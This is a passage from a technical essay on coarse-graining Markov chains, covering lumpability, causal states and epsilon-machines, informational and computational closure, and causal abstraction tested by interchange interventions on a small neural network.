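Rosas notes that the blocks of any partition are the orbits of some group, since one can always take the group that shuffles states freely within each block. A symmetry argument for lumpability therefore also requires showing that the group's operations preserve the transition probabilities. A chain can be lumpable without such a symmetry. The three-state matrix at the start of this section is lumpable, but exchanging states 1 and 2 would change it, because state 1 stays put with probability 0.2 and state 2 with probability 0.1. Rosas names lumpability as the necessary condition, which is right when the macro level is predicted from its present value alone. The four-step cycle, however, is closed through its memory without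 being lumpable.

### How rare exact lumpability is

For a partition of n states into k blocks, Kemeny and Snell's condition imposes (n − k)(k − 1) independent equations on the transition matrix. Four states in two pairs give 2 equations for 12 free probabilities, and a hundred states in ten blocks give 810 equations. Transition probabilities chosen at random have zero chance of satisfying the equations exactly, so the lumpable chains form a null set, as Geiger (2022) notes in *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains*. A small random error in the estimated probabilities will therefore almost always destroy lumpability. Geiger and Temmel cite a related result by Leonid Gurvits and James Ledoux that lumpable chains are nowhere dense, meaning that every neighbourhood of a lumpable chain contains whole regions with no lumpable chains.

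These results don't imply that lumpability is rare in nature, because the transition probabilities of natural systems are not independent of each other. Forty molecules of the same gas satisfy all the lumpability equations for the Ehrenfest count because they are identical. But if link weights vary even slightly within each community of a network, the community label will generally be only nearly closed. The useful question for such a system is how much error the macro description introduces.

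### Searching for a nearly lumpable grouping

A natural measure of failure is the difference between the two sides of the entropy test:

$$C(f)=H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)-H(Z_{t+1}\mid X_t).$$

Geiger describes methods that search for the grouping with the smallest C, given a fixed number of macro states. Because C leaves out past macro values, it can be larger than the true one-step gap, as it is for the four-step cycle.

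Minimising C has a weakness. If the next macro value is a fair coin toss whatever the micro state, C is zero, and the search may settle on a grouping that predicts nothing. Blöchl, Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation*, use a cost with a second term and a weight β between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta=\beta\,I(X_t;X_{t+1}\mid Z_{t+1})+(1-\beta)\,I(X_t;Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t).$$

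C has weight 1 − β, and the term with weight β is the information about the present micro state lost by recording only the next micro state's block. With β = 0, minimising the objective favours the grouping whose macro process is closest to Markov. With β = 1/2, it is equivalent to maximising $I(Z_t;Z_{t+1})$, the information that consecutive macro values share.

Choosing β = 1/2 rules out the coin toss, but the score then depends only on the statistics of the macro record. The previous section gave two chains with the same macro record, one closed and one not. A grouping can therefore score well because its macro record is predictable, even when the micro state would add much to the prediction. Values of β between 0 and 1/2 are a compromise between the two faults. In practice the choice may matter little. Blöchl and colleagues used this score to group documents together with their words,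 and found that β made hardly any difference on newsgroup posts as long as there were enough clusters of words. It mattered somewhat more on film ratings.

A search cannot try every grouping, but it can start with every state in its own block and repeatedly merge the two blocks whose merger adds the least error. This is fast, but an early merger can rule out the best grouping. Spectral methods instead use eigenvectors, the vectors that the transition matrix only multiplies by a number λ. If v is an eigenvector of the macro matrix, then giving each micro state the value that v has on its block yields an eigenvector of the micro matrix with the same λ. Some eigenvectors of a lumpable chain are therefore constant on each block. In the Ehrenfest gas, for example, n − 2z is such a vector, with λ = 1 − 2q/n. Spectral methods look for eigenvectors whose entries cluster around a few values, and group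 states with similar entries.

### How errors grow

Entropy measures such as C are averages, so a state that the chain visits once in a million steps contributes almost nothing to C, even if the macro law is badly wrong there. A guarantee that covers every state must use the worst case. The *total variation distance* between two probability laws is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let d be the largest total variation distance, over all micro states, between a micro state's probabilities for the next block and those of the macro law. Liu and Zhang use a quantity of this kind, which they call the closure defect, to decide whether a macro model is accurate enough.

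If we start the micro chain and the macro model in the same block, their sequences of blocks over T steps differ in total variation by at most

$$1-(1-d)^T\le Td.$$

To see why, we can run both together and draw their random choices so that they agree as often as possible. As long as they are in the same block, they move to the same next block with probability at least 1 − d. They therefore agree for all T steps with probability at least $(1-d)^T$, so the two distributions differ by at most $1-(1-d)^T$. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this bound for Markov chains with labelled states, including those with uncountably many states, and show that it is tight.

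The following example reaches the bound. Suppose a block contains a state the chain never leaves, but the macro law assigns probability 0.01 to leaving the block at each step. Then d is 0.01. If the chain starts in that state, the macro law predicts that it will leave the block within 100 steps with probability 0.63, but the true probability is zero.

The bound can also be far larger than the true error. In the chain with a gap of 0.041 bits, state 3 leaves A with probability 1/10 and the macro law gives 1/30, so d is 1/15. For ten steps, the bound is 0.50. After one step, if the chain is still in A, all three states in A are equally likely, as the macro law requires, so the true error starting from state 3 is 1/15 however long the forecast. Whether errors accumulate depends on whether the chain preserves or scrambles the detail that the macro description leaves out, and d does not measure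 this.

The bound also depends on comparing each state with the macro law of its block, because being close to some other state in the block is not enough. In a long series of states, each may differ only slightly from the next while the first and last behave in opposite ways. Bian and Abate warn that a looser definition of approximate bisimulation, used in some other papers, allows errors close to 1 after only two steps, however small the tolerance.

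In a continuous-time Markov chain, which can jump at any moment rather than at fixed steps, each state also has a rate at which the chain leaves it. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) therefore uses two tolerances, one for the jump probabilities and one for the difference between the logarithms of the rates.

### Discarded detail returns as memory and noise

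A coarse-grained Markov chain usually depends on more of its past than the original does. Geiger describes this as a trade-off in which reducing the number of states simplifies the data but complicates the process that generates it.

The Ehrenfest gas with three molecules shows how this happens. The count of molecules on the left is closed, so it can serve as the micro process, with values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The macro variable is the chamber that holds the majority. Counts of 2 and 3 share a macro value, but from 2 the majority changes sides if one of the two molecules on the left moves, while from 3 it cannot change at the next step. The majority is therefore not lumpable.

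Let q be 1/2. Immediately after the majority has moved to the left, the count must be 2, and the chance that the majority moves back at the next step is 1/3. If it stays on the left, the third molecule may have joined the other two, so the chance of moving back falls to 1/4. After another step without a change, the chance is 2/9, and it eventually levels off near 0.21. The forecast therefore depends on how long the majority has lasted, so the coarse-grained process has memory. The observer still doesn't know whether the count is 2 or 3, and this uncertainty acts as noise. In physics, the Mori–Zwanzig formalism similarly splits the exact equation for a macro variable into terms for its present value, its past and noise.

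If q = 1, a molecule moves at every step and the noise disappears. The majority always arrives on the left with a count of 2. For as long as it stays there, the count must alternate between 2 and 3. The present majority alone leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one. The whole record leaves 0.69 bits, the same as the count does, so the gap is zero.

Geiger and Temmel identify a general condition for this, *single entry*, under which the chain can move from each micro state to at most one member of each block. Someone who knows the starting state can then follow the exact micro path from the macro record alone. For irreducible, aperiodic chains, they prove that the macro record then has the same entropy per step as the micro record, so the macro past predicts the macro future as well as the micro past does. Neither the condition nor the theorem limits the length of the memory. In the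 three-molecule gas with q = 1, no fixed number of past values is always enough, because the majority can stay on one side for arbitrarily long. But the observer doesn't have to store the whole record, only whether the majority has been on its present side for an odd or an even number of steps.

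## What are causal states, and when does a macro level run its own computation?

In the three-molecule gas where a molecule moves at every step, an observer of the majority has to remember only which side the majority is on now and whether it has been there for an odd or even number of steps. These two facts sort all possible records into four sets, and each set is a *causal state*.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same causal state when they give the same probabilities for futures of every length:

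$$x_{\le t}\sim x'_{\le t}\iff p(X_{t+1:t+L}\mid x_{\le t})=p(X_{t+1:t+L}\mid x'_{\le t})\ \text{ for every } L.$$

The word "causal" has a weak meaning here, following Hume. A state only has to lead to a fixed distribution of successors, and that alone doesn't determine what would happen under an intervention.

We can construct the causal states by grouping histories that give the same forecast, then lengthening the forecast one step at a time. Take the cycle a → b → c → d, which produces the letters A, A, B, B over and over. Its histories end in AA, AB, BB or BA. A one-step forecast groups AA with AB, since B follows both, and BB with BA, since A follows both. A two-step forecast separates AA from AB, because the next two letters are BB after AA but BA after AB. It also separates BB from BA. Longer forecasts split nothing further, so the letter sequence has four causal states. In general,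 each extra step can split groups but never merge them, and the causal states are the groups that remain when the forecast has no limit.

For a Markov chain, comparing predictions one step ahead is always enough to find the causal states. Two states belong to the same causal state exactly when their rows in the transition matrix are identical. The first section's chain, which jumps from 1 or 2 to 3 or 4 and back, has four states but only two causal states.

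A process can have few causal states even when there is no limit on how many past symbols the best forecast may need. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) gives the example of the Even Process, a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which the 1s come only in blocks of even length. After an even number of 1s (or none), the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after an odd number it must be 1. A block of 1s can be arbitrarily long, so an observer may have to look back arbitrarily far to count the 1s since the last 0. But the forecast depends only on whether that count is odd or even, so there are two causal states.

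An observer who starts watching in the middle of a block of 1s doesn't know which state the process is in until the first 0 appears. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) calls the observer's provisional states before that point *transient*, since the observer never returns to them after leaving, and calls the others *recurrent*. The definition above assumes an endless past, so the rest of the theory mostly concerns recurrent states.

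### Why no other grouping does better

A causal state forecasts the future as well as the complete history does, because all the histories in it give the same forecast. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any other grouping that forecasts equally well must be a finer version of the causal states. If a grouping put histories from two causal states into one set, its forecast for that set would blend two different distributions, and a blend has more entropy than its parts have on average. For example, if we merge AA with BA in the cycle, the forecast for the next letter becomes a fair coin toss, with 1 bit of uncertainty, although each history alone leaves none. So each set in an equally good grouping must lie inside a single causal state, apart from histories with zero probability.

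The causal state is therefore a function of the set. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable, so the entropy of the causal state is the least memory an observer needs to make the best forecast. Shalizi and Crutchfield call this entropy the *statistical complexity* of the process. If another grouping gives the same forecast with the same entropy, its sets match the causal states one to one, so the two groupings are the same.

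This minimum applies to observers who want to forecast futures of all lengths. An observer who only wants to predict the next letter of the cycle could merge AA with AB and BB with BA, and would need 1 bit of memory instead of 2. But that observer couldn't update the memory from the letters alone, because a B after AA leads to AB, which is in the same set, while a B after AB leads to BB, which is in the other set.

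The statistical complexity can be much larger than the information that the past shares with the future. The Golden Mean Process, another example from Barnett and Crutchfield, never produces two 0s in a row, and after a 1 both symbols are equally likely. Like the Even Process, it has two causal states with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, which gives a complexity of 0.92 bits. In the Even Process, the number of 1s before the next 0 is even in one state and odd in the other. An observer can therefore work out the present state from the future, and past and future share all 0.92 bits. In the Golden Mean Process, a future that begins with 1 can follow either state, and past and future share only 0.25 bits. The observer needs the full 0.92 bits of memory in both cases.

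### Reading the states as a machine

The present causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. Let h and h′ be two histories in the same causal state, and add the same symbol s to both. The probability that a sequence w comes next is

$$p(w\mid hs)=\frac{p(sw\mid h)}{p(s\mid h)}.$$

The numerator and the denominator are both the same for h′, so the extended histories also share a causal state. In computer science, a machine with this property is called *deterministic*, even if the next symbol can't be predicted.

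The causal states form a Markov chain, however long the memory of the original process. The present causal state gives the probabilities for the next symbol, and that state and the symbol together determine the next state, so knowing earlier states doesn't help predict the next one.

A process's causal states and their transition probabilities make up its *epsilon-machine*. Rosas and colleagues describe two ways to read it. As a generator, it is a hidden Markov chain that produces the data as it moves from state to state. As an automaton, it takes the data as input and changes state accordingly, as an elevator's controller does when someone presses a button. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* uses the word "computational" because the machine shows how a process stores information and how new inputs transform that information. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes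 the epsilon-machine as the process's effective theory, comparable to equations of motion.

The comparison with an elevator is limited because button presses come from outside the elevator, while the input to an epsilon-machine is the output of the process it models. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that forecasts may use only the past of that process. Barnett and Crutchfield removed this restriction by constructing a similar machine, the epsilon-transducer, for a process that responds to another process.

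### Two machines for one macro level

A macro process Z has an epsilon-machine of its own, which an observer can build from macro histories without knowing anything about the micro level. Call its causal states E′, and those of the micro process E. Rosas and colleagues add another machine, which groups micro histories by what they predict about the macro future only:

$$x_{\le t}\approx x'_{\le t}\iff p(Z_{t+1:t+L}\mid x_{\le t})=p(Z_{t+1:t+L}\mid x'_{\le t})\ \text{ for every } L.$$

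This is the *upsilon-machine* of Z, with states U. On a laptop, two histories that differ only in some electron spins would normally share an upsilon state, because they lead to the same program output. By the argument about blended forecasts, the upsilon states are the coarsest grouping of micro histories that predicts Z as well as the full micro history does.

Z is *causally closed* when its two machines coincide, meaning that each state of E′ corresponds to exactly one state of U. Every micro distinction that affects the macro future is then reflected in the macro past.

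Z is *computationally closed* when the causal states of Z are a function of the causal states of X:

$$E'_t=f^*(E_t).$$

One can then get from X to the epsilon-machine of Z in two ways, either by coarse-graining the data with f and building a machine from the result, or by building the machine for X and merging its states with f*. Both routes end at the same machine, so the diagram of these operations commutes. In terms of effective theories, a scientist who has the micro theory can get the macro theory by simplifying it.

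Rosas and colleagues describe an automaton with three input symbols. The symbols a and b move it around within a group of states, and c moves it to the next group. If we record a and b as 0 and c as 1, the groups still form a deterministic machine, which stays in the same group on a 0 and moves to the next on a 1. If we instead record b and c as the same symbol, the input no longer determines whether the machine stays in its group, so these groups no longer work as the states of a machine.

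### A macro machine with infinitely many states

Coarse-graining can make the machine larger. Rosas and colleagues describe a type of three-state chain for which this happens, and the following numbers fit it:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&1/3&1/3\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\1/2&0&1/2\end{pmatrix}$$

The states are a, b and c, in that order. The rows for a and b are identical, so X has two causal states, {a, b} and {c}. Let the macro value be A when the chain is in a, and B when it is in b or c.

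Whenever the observer sees an A, the micro state must be a, so nothing before the last A matters. After one B, the chain is in b or c with equal probability, and the chance that A comes next is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, or 0.417. With each further B, it becomes more likely that the chain is in c, because c can never lead to b:

| Bs since the last A | Chance that the state is b | Chance of A next |
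|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (the state is a) | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.452 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.471 |

After n Bs, the chance that the state is b is $1/(2\cdot1.5^n-1)$. This chance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the chance of A keeps rising towards 0.5 and never takes the same value twice. Each row of the table is therefore a separate causal state of Z, and the table continues forever, so Z has infinitely many causal states. A function of the two micro causal states can take at most two values, so Z isn't computationally closed.

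The upsilon-machine has only two states, {a, b} and {c}, since the chance of A is 1/3 from a or b and 1/2 from c. It predicts Z better than the infinite epsilon-machine of Z does, because its observer sees the state of the chain, while the macro observer sees only the letters. From {a, b}, the letter B may mean that the chain is now in b or c, so the letters don't determine the next upsilon state. The macro observer has to keep estimating the probability that the chain is in c, and this estimate can take infinitely many values.

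The statistical complexity rises from 0.97 bits for the micro process to 2.26 bits for the macro process, yet the one-step closure gap is only about 0.01 bits. An observer who remembers only the last letter predicts the next one almost as well as an observer with the whole macro record, losing about 0.001 bits. Computational closure is a yes-or-no property, so it fails here even though the level is very nearly informationally closed. Using the criterion in practice would require some tolerance for approximate machines.

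### Causal and informational closure are equivalent

Informational closure requires only that two amounts of information be equal, and causal closure requires two machines to have the same states, which sounds much stricter. The first theorem of Rosas and colleagues is that the two conditions are equivalent. Because the upsilon state holds everything that the micro past can tell about Z, and E′ holds everything that the macro past can, the closure gap is

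$$I(U_t;Z_{t+1:t+L})-I(E'_t;Z_{t+1:t+L}).$$

If the upsilon-machine and the epsilon-machine of Z coincide, the gap is zero. Conversely, when the gap is zero, the micro and macro forecasters give the same probabilities after every history that can occur. The upsilon-machine sorts histories by the micro forecast and the epsilon-machine of Z sorts them by the macro forecast, so the two machines sort histories in the same way.

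The theorem also covers coarse-grainings that take a stretch of history as input. As Rosas and colleagues acknowledge, earlier results by Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues imply the equivalence for functions of a Markov chain's present state.

Any level that passes the informational test is therefore also causally closed, as defined here. An analyst can measure the closure gap without building either machine. The theorem also shows that a level fails because some micro histories with different consequences for Z look the same in the macro record.

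### From informational to computational closure

The second theorem is that informational closure implies computational closure, provided that the macro value is a function of the present micro state. To get the probability of a macro future, one adds up the probabilities of all the micro futures that f maps to it:

$$p(z_{t+1:t+L}\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_{f(x_{t+1:t+L})=z_{t+1:t+L}}p(x_{t+1:t+L}\mid x_{\le t}).$$

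Two histories that give the same forecast for X also give the same forecast for Z, so the causal state of X determines the upsilon state, whether or not Z is closed. If Z is closed, its upsilon states are its causal states, so the causal state of X determines those too.

The sum above works only if the macro future depends on the micro future alone. Suppose X is a series of fair coin tosses and $Z_t$ records the last two tosses, $(X_{t-1},X_t)$. Z is informationally closed, since its past contains the entire past of X. The first half of its next value, $X_t$, is already known, so Z has two causal states, one for each result of the latest toss. X has only one causal state, because past tosses don't help predict future ones, so the causal state of X doesn't determine the causal state of Z.

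To show that the restriction is necessary, Rosas and colleagues offer a different example, a Markov chain observed one step late, so that $Z_t=X_{t-1}$. They calculate a gap of zero, but this can't be right for a chain with any randomness. The next macro value $Z_{t+1}$ is the present micro state $X_t$, so the micro observer already knows it while the macro observer has to guess.

### Computational closure with a large gap

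The converse of the second theorem is false. Rosas and colleagues adapt the following chain from the work of Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, with states 1 and 2 merged into A, and 3 and 4 into B:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5&0&0\\0&0&0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5&0&0\\0&0&0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The next letter is certain to be A from states 1 and 3, and B from states 2 and 4. (In one formula, Rosas and colleagues name 1 and 4 as the states that lead to A, which contradicts the matrix.) But a step into A is equally likely to land on 1 or 2, and a step into B is equally likely to land on 3 or 4. If the chain starts with all four states equally likely, the letters are therefore a series of fair coin tosses. The current state then gives 1 bit of information about the next letter and the macro record gives none, so the gap is 1 bit.

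If the macro process Z is a series of fair coin tosses, it has one causal state. Merging all the states of any machine gives a one-state machine, so Z is computationally closed, even though everything that determines its next letter lies below the macro level.

This also happens when the macro machine is not trivial. The chain from the second section with a gap of 0.041 bits has three causal states, {1, 2}, {3} and {4}. The letter A covers states 1, 2 and 3, and B covers only state 4. The letters form a Markov chain with different forecasts after A and after B, so they have two causal states. Merging {1, 2} with {3} and leaving {4} unchanged gives these two states. The level is therefore computationally closed, even though the micro state still improves the forecast.

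Here are five examples side by side:

| Chain | Causal states of X | Upsilon states | Causal states of Z | One-step gap (bits) | Computationally closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-step cycle with letters A, A, B, B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Chain from the second section | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.041 | Yes |
| Three states, with a infinite macro machine | 2 | 2 | Infinitely many | 0.01 | No |
| First section's altered chain, where 2 jumps to 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | No |
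| Four states, with letters like coin tosses | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The altered chain from the first section shows that equal numbers of states aren't enough. States 2, 3 and 4 have the same row, so the causal states of X are {1} and {2, 3, 4}, while the letters group the states as {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Micro histories ending in 2 and in 3 lead to the same distribution over futures, but the macro observer sees A after the first and B after the second, and makes different forecasts. Merging {1} and {2, 3, 4} can't reproduce that difference, because 2 and 3 are already in the same causal state.

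Once the gap is above zero, its size and whether the macro level is computationally closed therefore vary independently. Showing that a macro machine is a simplified version of the micro machine doesn't establish how much the micro state would add to a forecast.

### Lumping the causal states

Kemeny and Snell's theory applies to Markov chains. Many processes are not Markov, but their causal states always are, so we can ask whether the causal states are lumpable. The third theorem of Rosas and colleagues relates the two types of lumpability to the two types of closure.

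X has a computationally closed macro process exactly when its causal states are weakly lumpable. If a macro process Z is computationally closed, then merging the causal states of X gives the causal states of Z. The causal states of any process form a Markov chain, so the causal states of X are weakly lumpable. Conversely, suppose that some merging of the causal states of X gives a Markov chain, and treat that chain as a macro process. Its present value is enough to forecast its future, so its causal states are either its values or groups of them. Either way, they come from merging the causal states of X, as computational closure requires.

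If the chain of causal states is irreducible and aperiodic, an informationally closed macro process gives a strongly lumpable merging of causal states, and a strongly lumpable merging gives an informationally closed process. For the first direction, suppose that Z is a function of the present micro state and is informationally closed. The causal state of X then predicts the next macro value no better than the causal state of Z does. Since the next macro value and the present causal state of Z determine Z's next causal state, the causal state of X doesn't improve the prediction of Z's next causal state either. By Geiger and Temmel's entropy test, merging the causal states of X into those of Z is therefore strongly lumpable. The converse holds because, in a strongly lumpable merging, every causal state within a block has the same probabilities for the next block.

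The theorem concerns f*, which merges causal states, not f, which merges micro states. This is why the four-step cycle is closed even though its micro states are not lumpable into A and B. Each causal state of the letters corresponds to one position in the cycle, so f* merges nothing, and a grouping that merges nothing is always strongly lumpable. The theorem as stated doesn't cover the cycle, because the cycle is periodic, but the conclusion holds. In the altered chain, by contrast, the micro states are weakly lumpable into A and B, but the causal states can't be merged to give the machine for the letters.

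Rosas and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that a process has informationally closed levels if and only if its causal states are strongly lumpable. This is correct about which closed levels a process has, but to find out whether a particular Z is closed, one still has to compare its forecasts with those of the micro level. In the chain whose letters are like coin tosses, f* merges all the causal states into one. That merging is strongly lumpable, as it is for every chain, so the theorem guarantees a closed process. But that process is a constant, and the coin tosses themselves have a gap of 1 bit.

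The connection with lumpability also makes computational closure more fragile. Weak lumpability, unlike strong lumpability, can depend on the starting distribution. A system may therefore depart from its macro machine for a while after someone disturbs it, even if the machine described it exactly before.

Given the theorem, one way to look for closed levels is to apply the search methods for lumpable groupings to the causal states instead of the micro states. This requires the epsilon-machine of the micro process. Shalizi and Crutchfield assume the exact probabilities of all sequences are known. For data from large systems, Rosas and colleagues say that estimating large epsilon-machines is the main obstacle.

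### Closed levels that compute nothing, or nothing new

A closed level can be pure noise, with a one-state machine that does nothing. Rosas and colleagues therefore classify closed levels by whether the macro machine has more than one state and whether it differs from the micro machine.

The count of molecules in the Ehrenfest gas passes both tests. With 40 molecules and some chance that none moves, the micro machine has about 1.1 trillion states and the count's machine has 41. The first section's four-state chain illustrates two other cases. Merging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives a process that alternates between A and B, and its machine has the same two alternating states as the micro machine. Merging 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives a series of coin tosses, which has a gap of zero and a machine with one state. In the remaining case, the micro process is itself a series of independent random draws,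 so its machine has one state, and so does the machine of every function of its present state.

Different coarse-grainings can also have the same machine, in which case Rosas and colleagues call them *computationally equivalent*. For example, if a system contains two exact copies of a process, each copy is a closed level, but both carry out the same computation. Rosas and colleagues therefore organise a system's closed levels by their machines instead of by their coarse-grainings.

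The three-molecule gas has two equivalent macro levels: the number of molecules on the left and the side that holds the majority. When a molecule moves at every step, the count takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each is a causal state. The majority takes only two values, but its record has four causal states, which correspond exactly to the four counts. Each level carries 1.12 bits of information about its own future. The full list of molecule positions carries 1.42 bits about its own future, so 0.29 bits concern individual molecules and play no part at either macro level.

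## Does closure under observation guarantee closure under intervention?

An analyst can measure the closure gap, and so test for causal closure as Rosas and colleagues define it, without intervening on the system. They take such a test to support claims about interventions only if X describes the system in full. Otherwise the test shows only Granger causation, which means that the past of one series improves forecasts of another. They treat a full description as equivalent to a second condition, that interventions respect the conditional probabilities that describe X, but a system of two bits shows that the two conditions are not quite equivalent.

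### Two bits that always agree

At each step, the bits Y and W both take the value that W had one step earlier, and with probability 0.1 both then flip:

$$Y_{t+1}=W_{t+1}=W_t\oplus N_t.$$

Here $N_t$ is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and $\oplus$ means that a 1 flips the bit. Both bits use the same random draw, so they are always equal.

Let the micro state be the pair (Y, W) and the macro variable be Y. Anyone who sees Y also knows W, so the micro record adds no information and the gap is zero. In the data, Y appears to store its own value. It stays the same with probability 0.9, and its past provides 0.53 bits of information about its next value.

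Suppose both bits are 0 and someone sets Y to 1 without changing W. Someone who relied on the data would predict that Y will be 1 at the next step with probability 0.9. The true probability is 0.1, the same as without the intervention, because Y doesn't affect the next value of either bit.

The forecast fails because the state Y = 1, W = 0 never occurs naturally, so the data can't give conditional probabilities for it. Incomplete observation isn't the cause, since the pair (Y, W) is the whole system. If the experimenter also sets W to 1, the forecast is correct.

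Testing for strong lumpability does reveal the problem, because the test covers all four combinations of the bits. When Y is 0, the next Y is 1 with probability 0.1 if W is 0 and 0.9 if W is 1, so two states in the same block give different forecasts. The entropy test misses this because the states in which Y and W differ never occur. If an experimenter instead sets the pair at random, with all four states equally likely, knowing Y leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its next value and knowing both bits leaves 0.47, so the gap is 0.53 bits.

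A small one-step gap in the observed data doesn't guarantee closure under intervention either. Suppose Y also makes an independent copying error once in a hundred steps. All four states now occur, but the one-step gap is at most 0.023 bits, and setting Y still has no effect on the next step.

### Requiring two models to agree about interventions

The theory of *causal abstraction* includes interventions in the definition of a valid macro level. A causal model consists of variables, an equation that computes each variable from others, and random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations with constants. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use two translations: τ turns low-level states into high-level ones, and ω does the same for interventions. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level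 model if

$$P\big(\tau(X)\mid do(i)\big)=P\big(Y\mid do(\omega(i))\big)\quad\text{for every allowed intervention } i,$$

where X and Y now stand for the variables of the low-level and high-level models. One can intervene on the low-level model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the high-level model, and both routes must give the same probabilities. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) describes this as the requirement that interventions and transformations commute.

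Under the translation ω, every high-level intervention must have at least one low-level implementation. The translation must also preserve order. If one intervention extends another, as removing two light bulbs extends removing one, the translated interventions must be related in the same way.

Rubenstein and colleagues use cholesterol to illustrate how a high-level model can fail under intervention. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but raising it increased the disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. The total is the sum of two types, harmful LDL and protective HDL. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can produce the same total with opposite effects on the heart, so no model that contains only the total can predict both results. If every allowed diet changed the two types in the same fixed proportion, the total would determine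 both, and the simpler model could be exact. Whether a high-level model is valid therefore depends on which interventions are allowed.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern objected in 2019 that a convenient choice of probability distribution can hide differences between the two models. They proposed stricter definitions. In a *constructive abstraction*, which builds on their work, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, whose values determine its value. Some low-level variables may belong to no group.

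### Copying a state from another run

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with a small neural network. (This is Atticus Geiger, not the Geiger of the lumpability theorems.) The high-level model is a circuit with four input bits. Its variable $B_1$ is 1 if the first two bits are equal, $B_2$ is 1 if the last two are equal, and the output C is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

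In the network, two neurons hold the positive parts of $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$, and two more do the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The translation sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first two neurons have equal values, and treats $B_2$ likewise. Let a be the sum of the first two neurons and b the sum of the other two. The rest of the network computes

$$y=\max\big(0,\;|a-b|-0.99(a+b)\big),$$

and C is 1 when y is zero. (The sign before 0.99 has to be negative, since otherwise the network would give the wrong answer when both pairs differ.)

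To test whether these neurons represent $B_1$, we can use an *interchange intervention*, which sets part of the network to the values it would have on a different input. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, a is 0 and b is 1, so y is 0.01 and C is 0. If the input began with 1, 0 instead, the first two neurons would hold 1 and 0. We copy these values into the original run and leave everything else alone. Now a and b are both 1, so y is 0 and C is 1. C is also 1 in the circuit, since changing $B_1$ to 0 makes it equal to $B_2$.

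The agreement doesn't hold for every value we could give the neurons. Suppose the last two inputs agree and we set both of the first two neurons to 1. Their values are equal, so the translation gives $B_1$ = 1 and the circuit predicts C = 1. But a is 2 and b is 0, so y is 0.02 and C is 0. No input makes both neurons positive at once. Geiger and colleagues note that constructive abstraction limits interventions to states the model actually reaches on its inputs, and interchange interventions stay within this limit by design.

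Researchers often score a high-level model by the share of interchange interventions whose output it predicts correctly. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested this score and more than thirty others on models with known errors. One test resembles the example of the two bits. The true system computes m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2 separately from x, while in the false model m produces y through y = 1.5m + 0.5. The model and the system agree whenever nobody intervenes. If x is 1 and an experimenter sets m to 9, the false model predicts that y is 14, but y remains 5.

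The interchange score detected this error but missed four of the other five. In one of the missed cases, the false model gives an intermediate variable the wrong value, and a later step compensates for it. Copying the variable from another run preserves the compensation, so the output is always right. In another, the output depends on two variables that the explanation leaves out, but only when they differ, which never happens in normal operation. Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that also disturbs the omitted variables, and it detected all six errors. They designed both the measure and the six tests, so this is weaker evidence than detecting errors that someone else chose.

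### How the commuting diagram relates to lumpability

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) traces different accounts of levels to different readings of one commuting diagram. For a Markov chain with transition matrix P, let V be the matrix that has a 1 where a micro state belongs to a block and a 0 elsewhere, and let Q be the macro transition matrix. Strong lumpability, which lets one coarse-grain and run the system in either order, is the equation

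$$PV=VQ.$$

Each row of this equation describes an intervention that puts the system in one micro state and lets it run for a step. If P gives the correct transition probabilities from every state, including states that occur only under intervention, then strong lumpability is causal abstraction for interventions that set the whole state once and then let the system run.

Closure under observation doesn't guarantee closure under interventions that change how the system runs. In the Ehrenfest gas, the number of molecules on the left falls from z to z − 1 with probability qz/n. If someone permanently holds one of those molecules in place, the probability drops to q(z − 1)/n. The original macro law then no longer applies, even though the count is strongly lumpable.

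In the comparison mentioned in the first section, Pfante, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) examine four definitions of a closed level. Jost (2015), in *Object oriented models vs. data analysis*, lists them as informational closure, observational commutativity, commutativity through a transition kernel, and Markovianity. A transition kernel, such as Q, is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next macro value. Rosas and colleagues equate commutativity with their causal closure, which would make commutativity equivalent to informational closure. The equivalence holds if the diagram has to commute only from states the system actually visits. If it has to commute from every state, the two bits are a counterexample, because Y is informationally closed but no single law for Y works from all four states.

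### Woodward's conditional irrelevance

The philosopher James Woodward defends explanations at a macro level with a condition he calls *conditional irrelevance*. Suppose that a macro variable and the micro variables beneath it both make a difference to some effect. The micro variables are irrelevant, given the macro variable, if interventions that change them without changing the macro value leave the effect as it was. In the notation used here,

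$$P(\text{effect}\mid do(x))=P(\text{effect}\mid do(x'))\quad\text{whenever } f(x)=f(x').$$

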